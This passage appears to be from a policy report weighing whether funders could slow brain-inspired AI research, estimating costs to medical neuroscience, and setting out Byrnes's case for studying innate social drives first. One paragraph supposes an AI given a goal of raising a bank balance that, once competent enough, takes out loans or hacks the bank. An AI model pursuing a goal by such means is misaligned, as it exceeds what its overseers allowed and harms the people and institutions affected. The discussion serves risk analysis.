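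Only a small part of BRAIN's money goes to theories of how circuits compute. Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, put ten years of spending on the circuits programs at about $1 billion, out of roughly $3.7 billion in the table for those years. The part for theories, models and mathematical methods received $65 million, less than a seventh of what one start-up raised in June 2026. Its most popular products include software for analyzing recordings of neurons. The other circuits grants also had to include quantitative methods, so $65 million is a low estimate of what BRAIN spent on computational work.

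Bader and colleagues also report that many of BRAIN's five-year awards came with three years of funding, with the last two years dependent on an administrative review. NIH could use such a review to reconsider a project whose results had begun to look like a usable learning algorithm. It would lose that chance if it paid for all five years at the start. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* reports that paying upfront contributed to a 37% drop in neuroscience grants in 2025.

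BRAIN has also begun to consider NeuroAI as a research area. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* describes a two-day workshop that nearly 2,000 people attended. Participants said that understanding why brains are so efficient was an important goal, but the examples were mostly about energy, including neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of biological brains. Energy savings of that kind do not undermine thresholds based on the number of operations. Ngai told the workshop that NeuroAI was still in its infancy.

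The National Science Foundation (NSF) has named efficient AI as a goal more directly. In 2022 it began making grants under its Brain-Inspired Dynamics for Engineering Energy-Efficient Circuits and Artificial Intelligence program. In 2023 it committed $20 million over five years to an institute led by Columbia University that connects AI research with neuroscience. The intelligence agency IARPA, which paid for MICrONS, joined the BRAIN Initiative in 2014 to study computation in the brain, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *United States Neuroscience Initiatives*.

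To steer these grants, the agencies would need staff who can tell which studies of synapses might lead to an algorithm, and both NIH and NSF are short of staff. Early in 2026, acting directors ran 13 of NIH's 27 institutes and centers. By August, NSF had not replaced program officers who left the directorate that covers cognitive science or announced new calls for proposals there, according to The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026). In September, BRAIN gave applicants for one new grant about a month to apply, which a former recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

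### Foundations

The Simons Foundation (2026) launched a collaboration on November 2, 2026, to find out how energy shapes the brain's computation. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, so selection pressure to save energy has been strong. If the researchers find that the brain saves energy by doing fewer operations, engineers could copy the method on ordinary chips, but AI developers would gain much less if the savings come from the chemistry of neurons.

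The Gates Foundation has helped fund the Thousand Brains Project, which the company Numenta started in 2024 to build AI based on a theory of the cortex. The project publishes its code, so it resembles the openly shared work on small models that Byrnes fears most. A foundation could restrain it by attaching conditions to publication. The Astera Institute has funded AGI research that draws on neuroscience and has also employed Byrnes, who wants that research to fail for now.

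Foundations can spend as much as a government program in its early years. When BRAIN began, the Allen Institute for Brain Science pledged $60 million a year for related projects and the Kavli Foundation $4 million, according to Behavioral Scientist's *NIH Requests $4.5 Billion For White House BRAIN Initiative*. The Allen pledge was larger than NIH's first round of grants.

### Start-ups and large laboratories

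Flourish is the company closest to the imaginary cortex project. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The founders want to map real neurons and their connections, find the brain's "core algorithm", and build an AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts. This could take five to ten years, according to Pulse 2.0's *Flourish*.

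Flourish seems to want to save computation as well as power. *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, Slashdot's summary of a Wired article, describes the eventual aim as AI that needs a tiny fraction of current compute. Co-founder Thomas Reardon attributes the brain's advantage over AI to how engineers structure models rather than to hardware limits, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. If he is right, a better design would also save computation on existing chips.

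Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions, and i-SCOOP adds that the company had no product or benchmark result when it raised its funding.

Flapping Airplanes, a company that wants to train AI models on less data, raised $180 million in seed funding at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). When it announced the funding in January 2026, the company was two months old, had eleven people and was delaying taking on customers to concentrate on research. According to The Decoder, it estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, and it may abandon gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters. The low end of that range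 matches the earlier comparison between a child's words and a model's.

TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026) reports that Aidan Smith, one of the company's founders, suspects data-efficient models could be larger than today's and no cheaper to run. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with ten times the parameters on a hundred-thousandth of the text would take a ten-thousandth of the operations. But the model might have to read the text many times, or do far more work on each word, as the brain appears to. The company could therefore reach its goal without weakening chip controls.

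The Biological Computing Co. raised $25 million in seed funding, according to Fortune (2026). Its founders, two neurosurgeons, want to model mathematically how neurons respond to information, and eventually to offer an alternative to silicon and transformers. One of them told Fortune that the brain is billions of times more energy-efficient than silicon. Flourish, another company, says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain. Thirty times the brain's 20 watts is 600 watts, roughly what one such card draws, so Flourish seems to treat one card as equivalent to one brain. Neither figure measures how much computation learning takes.

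A funding rule based on the word "NeuroAI" would cover some irrelevant companies and miss some relevant ones. Hemispheric, which calls itself a NeuroAI start-up, raised $52 million, but its model reads brain activity from outside the skull (Dina, 2026, *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*). Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking up to $1 billion for AI designs that need far less training data, and it could find one without studying brains.

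Large laboratories do some of the biology themselves. Google Research helped a team led by Columbia University map the wiring of a part of the hindbrain that the elephantnose fish uses to process signals. The researchers combined the map with other evidence to produce what Google calls the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. MICrONS mapped far more tissue but did not yield a learning rule. The fish circuit resembles the cerebellum, so the result may reveal little about the cortex. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also invested in Flourish and Flapping Airplanes through its venture arm, GV.

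Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* says the company is meant to offer the independence of a PhD while narrowing the pay gap between universities and big technology companies. A young researcher on the cortex team might find that attractive even if the foundation approved the grant.

### A higher bar for grants that promise better AI

Nobody has adopted a safety filter for funding brain-inspired AI research. The closest is Ankit Patel's proposal, at a National Academies workshop in March 2024, that neuroscience experiments meant to advance AI should clear a higher bar for funding. As in his criticism of MICrONS, he was concerned with usefulness, not safety. He wanted neuroscientists to concentrate on clinically useful knowledge, such as how to use deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression. The proceedings present this as one speaker's view. Another speaker,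 Jonathan Cohen of Princeton, warned against policies that would inhibit the technology.

Patel's filter would save money but work badly as a safety measure. A reviewer who asks whether an experiment is likely to improve AI will reject the weak applications and approve the convincing ones, which a worried funder most wants to stop. Patel told the workshop that studying how brains learn from few examples could lead to more efficient algorithms, so the cortex team might pass his filter. A safety filter would need the opposite test, in which a better case that a project will produce an efficient learning algorithm is a stronger reason to refuse it.

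Applicants could get around either test by leaving AI out of the proposal. The cortex team could describe the same recordings as research on memory loss. Reviewers would then have to judge the experiment by what it could reveal, whatever its stated purpose.

### How much a public funding rule would miss

| Funder | Examples | Most direct lever | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agencies | NIH, NSF, IARPA | Choice of topics, grant conditions, reviews partway through | AI-relevant work that applicants describe as medical |
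| Foundations | Simons, Gates, Astera | Board policy, conditions on publication | Donors who want the research to succeed |
| Start-ups | Flourish, Flapping Airplanes, The Biological Computing Co. | Investors' terms, new legislation | Compute thresholds that a small training run never reaches |
| Large laboratories | Google | Company policy, staff norms, frontier-AI laws | Laws that cover trained models but not research on brains |

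Nobody publishes a total for this field, so any estimate of the share that a US public funding rule would miss depends on assumptions. The three start-ups' $705 million averages about $100 million a year over seven years. If foundations and large laboratories each add $30 million a year, the rule would miss about $160 million a year. BRAIN's circuits programs averaged $100 million a year in public money, and NSF and the other agencies might add $20 million.

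A broad rule that covered all $120 million would miss 57% of the spending. A narrow rule that covered only BRAIN's theory program, at $6.5 million a year, and the other agencies' $20 million would miss 91%, because it would also leave out the rest of BRAIN's circuits research. If Core Automation raised its billion and spent it over the same seven years, the shares missed would rise to 72% and 94%. These figures leave out other countries' programs.

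Even the narrow rule could matter if progress depended on total spending. If the search would otherwise take ten years, removing 9% of the effort would stretch it to about eleven, the one-year delay assumed in the column closer to Byrnes. If half the affected researchers found other funding, the delay would be about six months. The broad rule would cause a longer delay, but it would also stop most of BRAIN's research on circuits, which NIH funds as a basis for treating brain disorders.

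But budgets are a poor guide to where an idea will arise. Animal experiments and brain maps are expensive, while testing a new learning rule on a small model may take less than half an hour on one chip. The estimate gives the most weight to the expensive work, even if the cheaper work is more likely to produce the algorithm. It also treats public and private research as separate, although companies hire scientists trained on public grants and use publicly funded data.

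A project's stated purpose can be just as misleading. Google's researchers introduced the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. In the late 1970s the US Air Force paid for a University of Massachusetts project to explore a theory that neurons seek pleasure. Sutton and Barto began working together on that project, and temporal-difference learning grew out of their collaboration.

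## Whether medical neuroscience can be separated from research on learning algorithms

A funder who wants to delay an efficient learning algorithm needs a rule for which projects to refuse. The rule helps only if it blocks most of the research that reveals how the brain learns and allows most of the research on treating disease. It can fail by allowing a project that leads to the algorithm, or by blocking a harmless one, which delays medical research without making anyone safer.

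The earlier example of costs and benefits gives an idea of how accurate a filter would have to be. With the inputs closer to Greenblatt, restraint across the whole field gained $1.25 billion worth of safety and lost $10 billion worth of other benefits, mostly medical. Suppose a filter stops a share c of the research that could lead to the algorithm, loses a share m of the other benefits, and delays the discovery in proportion to c. Restraint then pays if

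$1.25 billion × c > $10 billion × m

so c has to be more than eight times m. If brain research has only one chance in four of being what finds the algorithm, as its record suggests, c has to be more than sixteen times m. With the inputs closer to Byrnes, restraint pays even without a filter. A good filter therefore matters most to people who take the danger seriously but think it fairly unlikely.

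### Synapses, memory and seizures

Experience strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others, a process called synaptic plasticity. Some neuroscientists study the proteins that produce these changes, and others study what determines which synapses change.

Research on the proteins has helped people with Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy, though not always by much. Memantine, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved in 2003, blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein that triggers many changes at synapses. *Therapeutic Approach to Alzheimer's Disease* puts its benefit at about 3 points on a 100-point test of cognition. Perampanel prevents seizures by blocking the AMPA receptor, and *The broad-spectrum activity of perampanel* explains that the number and properties of these receptors also determine how strong a synapse is. Other attempts have failed. *Epilepsy and EEG abnormalities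 in neurodegenerative dementias* describes a trial that tested a low dose of the epilepsy drug levetiracetam in 164 people with mild memory problems and early signs of Alzheimer's, aiming to calm overactive neurons. After 78 weeks, scores on a dementia scale had worsened by 1.12 points with the drug and 1.22 with placebo, a difference that could easily be chance.

An AI developer gains nothing from knowing that blocking AMPA receptors prevents seizures, but would find the experiment in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* far more useful. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in mice that were learning a new behavior, and found that synapses on different parts of the same neuron follow different rules. Each synapse has only local information, yet all the changes together have to improve the animal's behavior. Backpropagation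 solves this problem in artificial networks, and the researchers want to know how the brain solves it. They say their result could also lead to treatments for Alzheimer's, addiction, post-traumatic stress and autism, though it has not done so yet.

Sometimes one experiment studies both proteins and learning. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) let mice touch a piece of sticky tape. When the mice next encountered the tape, at least a day later, 63% avoided it, and other mice still did so after a month. The researchers then deleted a cannabinoid receptor from neurons that run from the cortex to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions. Among mice whose first contact was brief, 18% of those with the deletion learned to avoid the tape, compared with 63% of normal mice. Blocking NMDA receptors in the striatum made no difference.

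Drug researchers study receptors in similar ways, but this experiment also identified a mechanism for learning from a single example that needs only a few spikes. Learning to avoid tape is much simpler than learning a language, and the mechanism may only store memories quickly. But if a reviewer had removed the part about learning, what remained would not have been a medical study.

### Dopamine prediction errors

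The prediction errors that dopamine neurons signal follow a pattern that *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes, and it is easy to see with drops of juice:

- The animal expects 0 drops and gets 10. The error is 10 − 0 = +10, and the neurons fire faster than usual.
- It expects 10 drops and gets 10. The error is 10 − 10 = 0, and the neurons don't change their firing.
- It expects 10 drops and gets none. The error is 0 − 10 = −10, and the neurons fire more slowly than usual.

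If an animal corrects its prediction by half of each error, a steady reward of 10 drops moves the prediction from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, then to 8.75. A program that uses temporal-difference learning does the same arithmetic, but also includes changes in the reward it expects later.

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish used the same arithmetic to propose a theory of addiction. Suppose a drug acts directly on dopamine and produces an error of at least 4 every time, however much reward the person already expects. The prediction then keeps rising, by at least 2 with each dose, so the person values the drug more and more. The theory may eventually help patients, but methadone, a standard treatment for opioid addiction, acts on opioid receptors and dates from the 1960s, decades before the theory.

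A funder could refuse every project on prediction errors and still pay for trials of the Parkinson's drug tavapadon, because doctors don't need a theory of prediction errors to use such a drug. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and patients benefit from drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. Tavapadon imitates it by activating two types of dopamine receptor. *Tavapadon in Parkinson's disease* reports that in a 15-week trial with 57 patients, the drug improved scores on a standard movement test by 4.8 points more than a placebo did. The drug's developers have since run four larger trials.

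There may be little reason to refuse those projects, because engineers had the basic algorithm before anyone found it in dopamine neurons, as Dudhabhate and Costa also recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026). *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* calls temporal-difference learning a cornerstone of most practical successes of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The paper studies how the brain computes the prediction error, which developers have computed on ordinary chips for decades.

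Some recent findings go beyond the textbook algorithm. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a second dopamine signal that reflects how unexpected an action was, not how rewarding it was. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine in part of the striatum reflects a prediction based on only some of the available information. Makino and Suhaimi (2025), in *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, report neurons that add up prediction errors over different lengths of time. Here too, reinforcement learning theorists already knew that such sums make learning more efficient. A developer might get new ideas from the other two results, but neither shows how the cortex learns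 from so little data.

### Wiring maps and implants

Wiring maps have not yet produced a treatment. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that AI will use these maps to find "fingerprints" of psychiatric and neurological diseases, which are subtle differences between the wiring of healthy and ill brains. The largest human maps cover about a cubic millimeter, a millionth of a brain, so comparing many patients is still a long way off.

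The maps don't reveal much about learning yet either. Researchers finished the first complete map of a roundworm's nervous system decades ago, but nobody has fully explained the worm's behavior from it, even though the worm has only about three hundred neurons. A map doesn't show which chemicals the neurons use, or directly show how strong their connections are. Jain and Lichtman want to use AI to infer such missing details by combining maps with recordings of activity, and then to simulate whole circuits, including diseased ones.

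If they succeed, the medical and the dangerous uses will be very hard to separate. A simulation good enough to predict what happens when a drug blocks one receptor could also show an engineer what the circuit computes. It would reveal how the circuit learns only if it included the rules by which synapses change. (Some AI safety researchers want more mapping for a different reason, which is to find out how innate drives work.)

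Brain-computer interfaces are much easier to separate from research on learning algorithms. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tried to speak, a computer turned his brain activity into text at about 32 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it was 97.5% accurate. In 2012, another team described a paralyzed woman who used an implant to steer a robotic arm and drink coffee without help.

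Engineers who build such a device need to know which patterns of activity go with which intended sounds or movements, but not how the patient's cortex learned to control speech or movement. They train the decoding software with standard machine-learning methods. Research on how neurons change while a person or a monkey practices with an implant is an exception, because it records learning as it happens.

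### Models built for AI

Few patients would lose anything soon if a funder refused to pay for models of the cortex meant to improve AI. No treatment so far depends on these models, although supporters mention medical uses. Researchers build them solely to turn biology into an algorithm that runs on a computer.

A model of the hippocampus shows how short the step from neuroscience to a learning algorithm can be. In 2017 researchers described a kind of plasticity in mice that can form a memory of a place in a single pass. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (Wu and Maass, 2025) reduced it to a rule that takes a few lines of code. Each synapse in the model is either on or off. When a new experience arrives, a random 0.5% of the memory neurons receive a signal that opens them to change for about ten seconds. In those neurons, every synapse with an active input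 flips with probability one half. The other synapses stay as they are.

After each item is presented once, the network can recall it from an incomplete version. The network stores a single bit in each synapse, whereas older models of this kind of memory need synapses with many different strengths. Wu and Maass recommend the rule for chips that save energy by computing where they store their data. This kind of memory retrieves stored items, which ordinary computers already do very well, so the rule doesn't threaten chip controls. But if the mouse experiments had revealed a rule for general learning, turning it into a program might have been just as easy.

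The table places the five programs on the two scales. The ratings are rough judgments from the evidence above.

| Program | Medical value so far | Disclosure of new learning algorithms | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic plasticity | Medium | High | Hard |
| Dopamine prediction errors | High for dopamine drugs, low for the theory | Low to medium | Easy for drug trials, hard for experiments on learning |
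| Cortical wiring maps | None yet | Low to medium | Hard |
| Brain-computer interfaces | High, for few patients | Low | Easy |
| Models built for AI | Low | High | Easy |

### Four possible filters

The simplest filter would reject projects whose stated purpose is to improve AI. It would wrongly flag Hemispheric, the start-up that uses the NeuroAI label for a system that reads brain activity from outside the skull. It would probably miss the San Diego experiment, whose NIH grants came from the institutes for neurological disorders, deafness and mental health. The university mentioned brain-like AI in the subtitle of its announcement, but the researchers already had the result by then.

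A funder could filter applications by brain region and refuse work on the cortex, where Byrnes expects to find the algorithm. This would stop the speech implant, which records from the cortex and reveals little about learning. It could also miss Piette and colleagues' experiment, because the synapses they studied connect the cortex and the striatum, and applicants could describe the experiment as work on the striatum. The funder could extend the filter to everything Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, but that is most of the brain and includes the areas that Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and most strokes damage.

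Reviewers could also sort projects by level of description, approving studies of molecules, looking more closely at studies of circuits, and refusing studies of algorithms. They would refuse *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* unnecessarily, because it applies a well-known algorithm to behavioral therapy for autistic people. The sticky-tape experiment would get through again, this time as a study of cannabinoid and dopamine receptors. Neuroscientists often discover a learning rule by removing a molecule to see what the animal can no longer learn, so work on molecules can lead directly to an algorithm.

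The most promising filter would flag projects that plan to build a working model and benchmark it, that is, score it on standard tests. It would spare nearly all drug research and most animal experiments. The speech implant would again be a false alarm, since its decoder is a working model that researchers score on accuracy, but a funder could avoid this by counting only models meant to learn as the brain does. The misses are more serious. The filter would not have flagged the researchers who discovered the one-pass plasticity in mice. Wu and Maass, who turned it into a simple rule, work at universities in Hong Kong and Austria that an American funder's filter wouldn't reach. The filter would also miss anyone who works with small models and doesn't need a grant.

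### The case against any filter

Opponents can point out that nobody knows in advance which research will help patients. Chemists at the drug company Eli Lilly first made memantine in the 1960s as a possible treatment for diabetes, but it didn't work. Studies of plasticity also support a great deal of other research. The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* describes how Mario Senden of Maastricht University sorted the field's papers into 175 clusters by subject. The cluster on the molecular mechanisms of plasticity in the hippocampus was one of the main hubs, which dozens of others draw on. A filter that delayed work in that cluster would also harm research unrelated to AI.

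Applicants could also leave AI out of their proposals, often without lying. The San Diego researchers had a reason to mention AI because one of their funders was a fellowship program for AI in science. Under a safety filter, they would have a reason to describe the same experiment as a study of brain disease.

Disorders of the nervous system affected 3.40 billion people in 2021, 43% of the world's population, and contributed to 11.1 million deaths, according to the Global Burden of Disease figures in *Ultrasound neuromodulation in brain disorders*. They accounted for about 443 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The share of healthy life lost to brain disorders is larger when researchers include mental illness and addiction. *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* uses this broader definition and attributes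 26.6% of the country's loss of healthy life in 2023 to brain disorders.

Even a small delay in treating so much illness would be expensive. If restraint across the whole field caused a one-year delay in treatments that would have removed a thousandth of the global burden, people would lose about 443,000 years of healthy life. Valued at $50,000 each, those years would be worth $22 billion, more than twice the $10 billion in the worked example.

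But much of this burden has little to do with how the brain learns. The ten largest causes in *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021* (2024) include stroke, migraine, meningitis, nerve damage from diabetes and complications of premature birth. A World Health Organization official told UN News (2025) that doctors can prevent or effectively treat many neurological conditions, but that most people can't get the care. Between 1990 and 2021, the age-adjusted burden per person fell by 27%, while the total rose by 18% because there are more people and they live longer. The 443 million lost years are a better argument for medicine in general than for any particular study of synapses. Opponents of a filter would have to show how many of those years such studies are likely to save.

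### How much of the field is at issue

Defenders of a filter reply that very few neuroscientists build learning algorithms that could scale up to powerful AI, so a funder could stop that work and leave the rest alone. No published study counts this group, but some figures suggest that it is small. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) examined 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI-related terms in the title or abstract of 26,374 (3.1%). Interest in AI was strongest in research on neurodegenerative disease, so many of these papers probably used AI to analyze medical data. In the grant records, theories and models received about 6.5% of the BRAIN Initiative's money for circuits research.

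Fontaine's count could also be too low. It leaves out conference papers, which is how machine-learning researchers publish much of their work, and it ends before the recent start-ups. It also misses papers on new learning rules unless the title or abstract mentions AI. Computational models in general are far more common, appearing in 46% of Senden's clusters, so a filter that treated every model as suspicious would affect nearly half the field.

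When the relevant share is this small, even an accurate filter can stop mostly harmless work. Suppose 30 of 1,000 neuroscience projects could help lead to the algorithm. A broad filter that catches 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones would stop 27 relevant projects and 97 harmless ones. If NIH applied it to the $10.5 billion it spends on neuroscience in a year, it would hold up about $1.3 billion of research. A narrow filter that catches half the relevant projects and 1% of the harmless ones would stop 15 relevant projects and about 10 harmless ones, holding up about $260 million.

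| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant projects stopped (c) | 90% | 50% |
| All projects stopped (m, if benefits are spread evenly) | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| c ÷ m | 7 | 20 |

With the inputs closer to Greenblatt's, the broad filter falls short of the required ratio of eight, while the narrow filter exceeds both eight and sixteen. If the medical benefits at stake are worth $22 billion, the required ratios rise to about 18 and 35, and the narrow filter meets only the lower one. The filters' error rates are invented, and nobody has tested a filter on real applications. A funder could test one cheaply by having reviewers apply it to a few hundred old grant applications and comparing their choices with the projects' later findings.

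The calculation also gives all relevant projects equal weight, although the one that matters most might be an animal experiment that a narrow filter is designed to let through. For example, the foundation could fund the cortex team's recordings from animals as they learn but not its computer model, and patients would lose little. But if the recordings revealed the learning rule and the team published them, another group could build the model, just as Wu and Maass built theirs from other researchers' mouse experiments.

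## Biological evidence for studying innate drives first

The foundation could also redirect the cortex team to the hypothalamus, a change that Byrnes wants the whole field to make. He wants neuroscientists to learn how innate drives work, above all the social instincts, long before anyone learns how the cortex does its learning. If the cortex is understood first, developers might want their powerful learning algorithm to care about people, but nobody could tell them what to program. In 2023 he estimated that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms were working on the learning subsystem. They mostly study how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain computes the reward.

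In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* Byrnes explains why AI developers probably won't fill this gap themselves. He argues that an AI needs a few innate drives to become intelligent, such as curiosity and perhaps an attraction to human speech. Developers would then add whatever drive suits their purpose, such as increasing a bank balance, which would work until the AI was competent enough to take out loans or hack the bank. They could leave out the social instincts, because intelligence doesn't seem to depend on them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can learn, plan and correctly answer questions about ethics but aren't motivated by ethics.

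### How hunger trains the cortex

Hunger is the easiest drive to follow from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem:

1. Neurons in the hypothalamus monitor chemical signals of how much energy the body has. When energy runs low, one group, the AgRP neurons, becomes active.
2. Their activity causes the feeling of hunger and raises the reward for getting food. The hypothalamus also lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain.
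3. The animal eats something. Taste circuits in the brainstem, which need no training, respond to it as rich in energy.
4. The steering subsystem sends out a reward signal, partly by means of dopamine, and the learning subsystem strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before.
5. Cells in the learning subsystem learn to predict the reward. The smell of a bakery, or the idea of walking there, then becomes attractive before any food arrives.
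6. After the meal, another group of neurons in the hypothalamus suppresses appetite, and food brings less reward.

An engineer could write a crude version in one line:

reward = hunger × energy in the food

If hunger ranges from 0 to 1 and a pastry counts as 10, a starving animal gets a reward of 10 and a full one gets almost nothing. The steering subsystem can measure hunger directly from the body's chemistry and the pastry's value directly from the tongue.

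### Why kindness is harder to explain

The brain has to infer whether a friend is happy from what it has learned about people, because no sense organ measures it. The genome can't specify in advance where in the cortex that knowledge will be. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that protects it from birds by making it run when a dark shape expands overhead. Evolution couldn't have connected that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex starts out untrained and any of its neurons might come to represent a bird.

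Ideas such as "colleague" and "promise" raise the same difficulty. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame seems to come from an innate signal, but the hypothalamus has no representation of scientists or admiration. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. The brain can evidently solve some versions of it. Dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches a song memorized from an older bird, so the reward depends on something learned.

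Byrnes proposes a solution for people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and turn on a signal that means roughly "this is about another person". Through learning, the mere thought of a person comes to turn it on too. The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own body. Cells that have learned to recognize one's own pleasure then respond to the feeling that the cortex associates with the other person. The hypothalamus thus receives a sign of pleasure together with a sign that the pleasure is somebody else's. Simplified, the reward is

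reward = importance of the person × friendliness × the person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. If the person's importance is 1 and their pain counts as −5, a friend's pain gives a reward of −5, which is compassion. An enemy's pain gives +5, which is spite.

Guilt is even harder to explain, because its trigger is the belief that one has done wrong. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval, since it responds strongly to eye contact, when the other person is probably thinking about them. This might explain part of guilt, but Byrnes doesn't work out a circuit for guilt in the paper.

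In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls his examples of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons represent friends and enemies. He suggests that experimenters find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its signals go, and study the destinations one by one.

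### Where the brain keeps its variety

The best anatomical evidence for the two-part picture comes from catalogs of brain cells. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice. They grouped the nuclei into 4,998 types, 97% of them neurons, and located 1,937 of the types in slices of another mouse's brain. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus, then the pons and medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla are all parts of the brainstem.

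Two of the atlas's authors, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, have since adopted Byrnes's division to explain this. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, also draw on other atlases from 2023, including those of Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*. They propose that the number of cell types in a region follows

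cell types = constant × (number of neurons)^a

with a below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If a were 0.5, a region with four times as many neurons would have twice as many types. If a were 1.5, it would have eight times as many. In their view, the cortex grows by adding copies of the same module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, while the hypothalamus and brainstem grow by adding specialized circuits for particular tasks.

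The total number of types depends heavily on method. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* describes another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 types. The regional pattern matters more than the total, and Chen and Macosko report that the atlases they used agree on it. But the pattern shows only that the genome specifies a lot of detail in the deep regions, and much of that detail has nothing to do with motivation. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper isn't independent support for his theory.

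More direct evidence comes from patients with electrodes deep in the brain. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity. These cases are scattered, and the current may also have affected nerve fibers that only pass through those regions. Still, the cases suggest that emotions as complicated as shame depend partly on the steering subsystem.

The cell counts also suggest that it will be hard to understand the drives before the cortex. If the cortex repeats one module and the hypothalamus has a different circuit for each job, the cortex should be easier to work out, and Byrnes agrees that it is. Chen and Macosko conclude that neuroscientists can't count on shared principles in the steering subsystem and will have to study thousands of cell types exhaustively.

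### Circuits for company and for care

Experiments on mice have already identified a few social circuits. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters for up to five days and measured how long they interacted during a ten-minute reunion. In all six strains, mice interacted longer after longer separations, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus was active when a mouse was alone, and another was active when it had company.

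The researchers then used light to control these neurons. When they activated the isolation neurons in ten mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Eight mice avoided a chamber where the researchers activated the same neurons, so the activity is probably unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in eight isolated mice reduced contact at the reunion, and activating the company neurons in six others had the same effect. The two groups of neurons resemble those for hunger and fullness.

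Touch was the most important input. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days still sought as much contact as mice that had lived alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but a bare tunnel made no difference.

Other experiments complicate this account. In *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026) found that long isolation early in life makes mice less interested in company and more afraid of it. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* describes a single group of dopamine neurons whose branches separately promote social approach, avoidance and exploration in male mice.

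Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying kindness, as distinct from wanting company, in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*. They injected the main pain-causing substance in bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where the mouse couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injury, but did so less when the researchers numbed the pain. This care depended on neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone vasopressin into the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. When the researchers used light to activate the receiving neurons in the amygdala, mice also groomed unhurt cagemates, and made licking movements even when alone.

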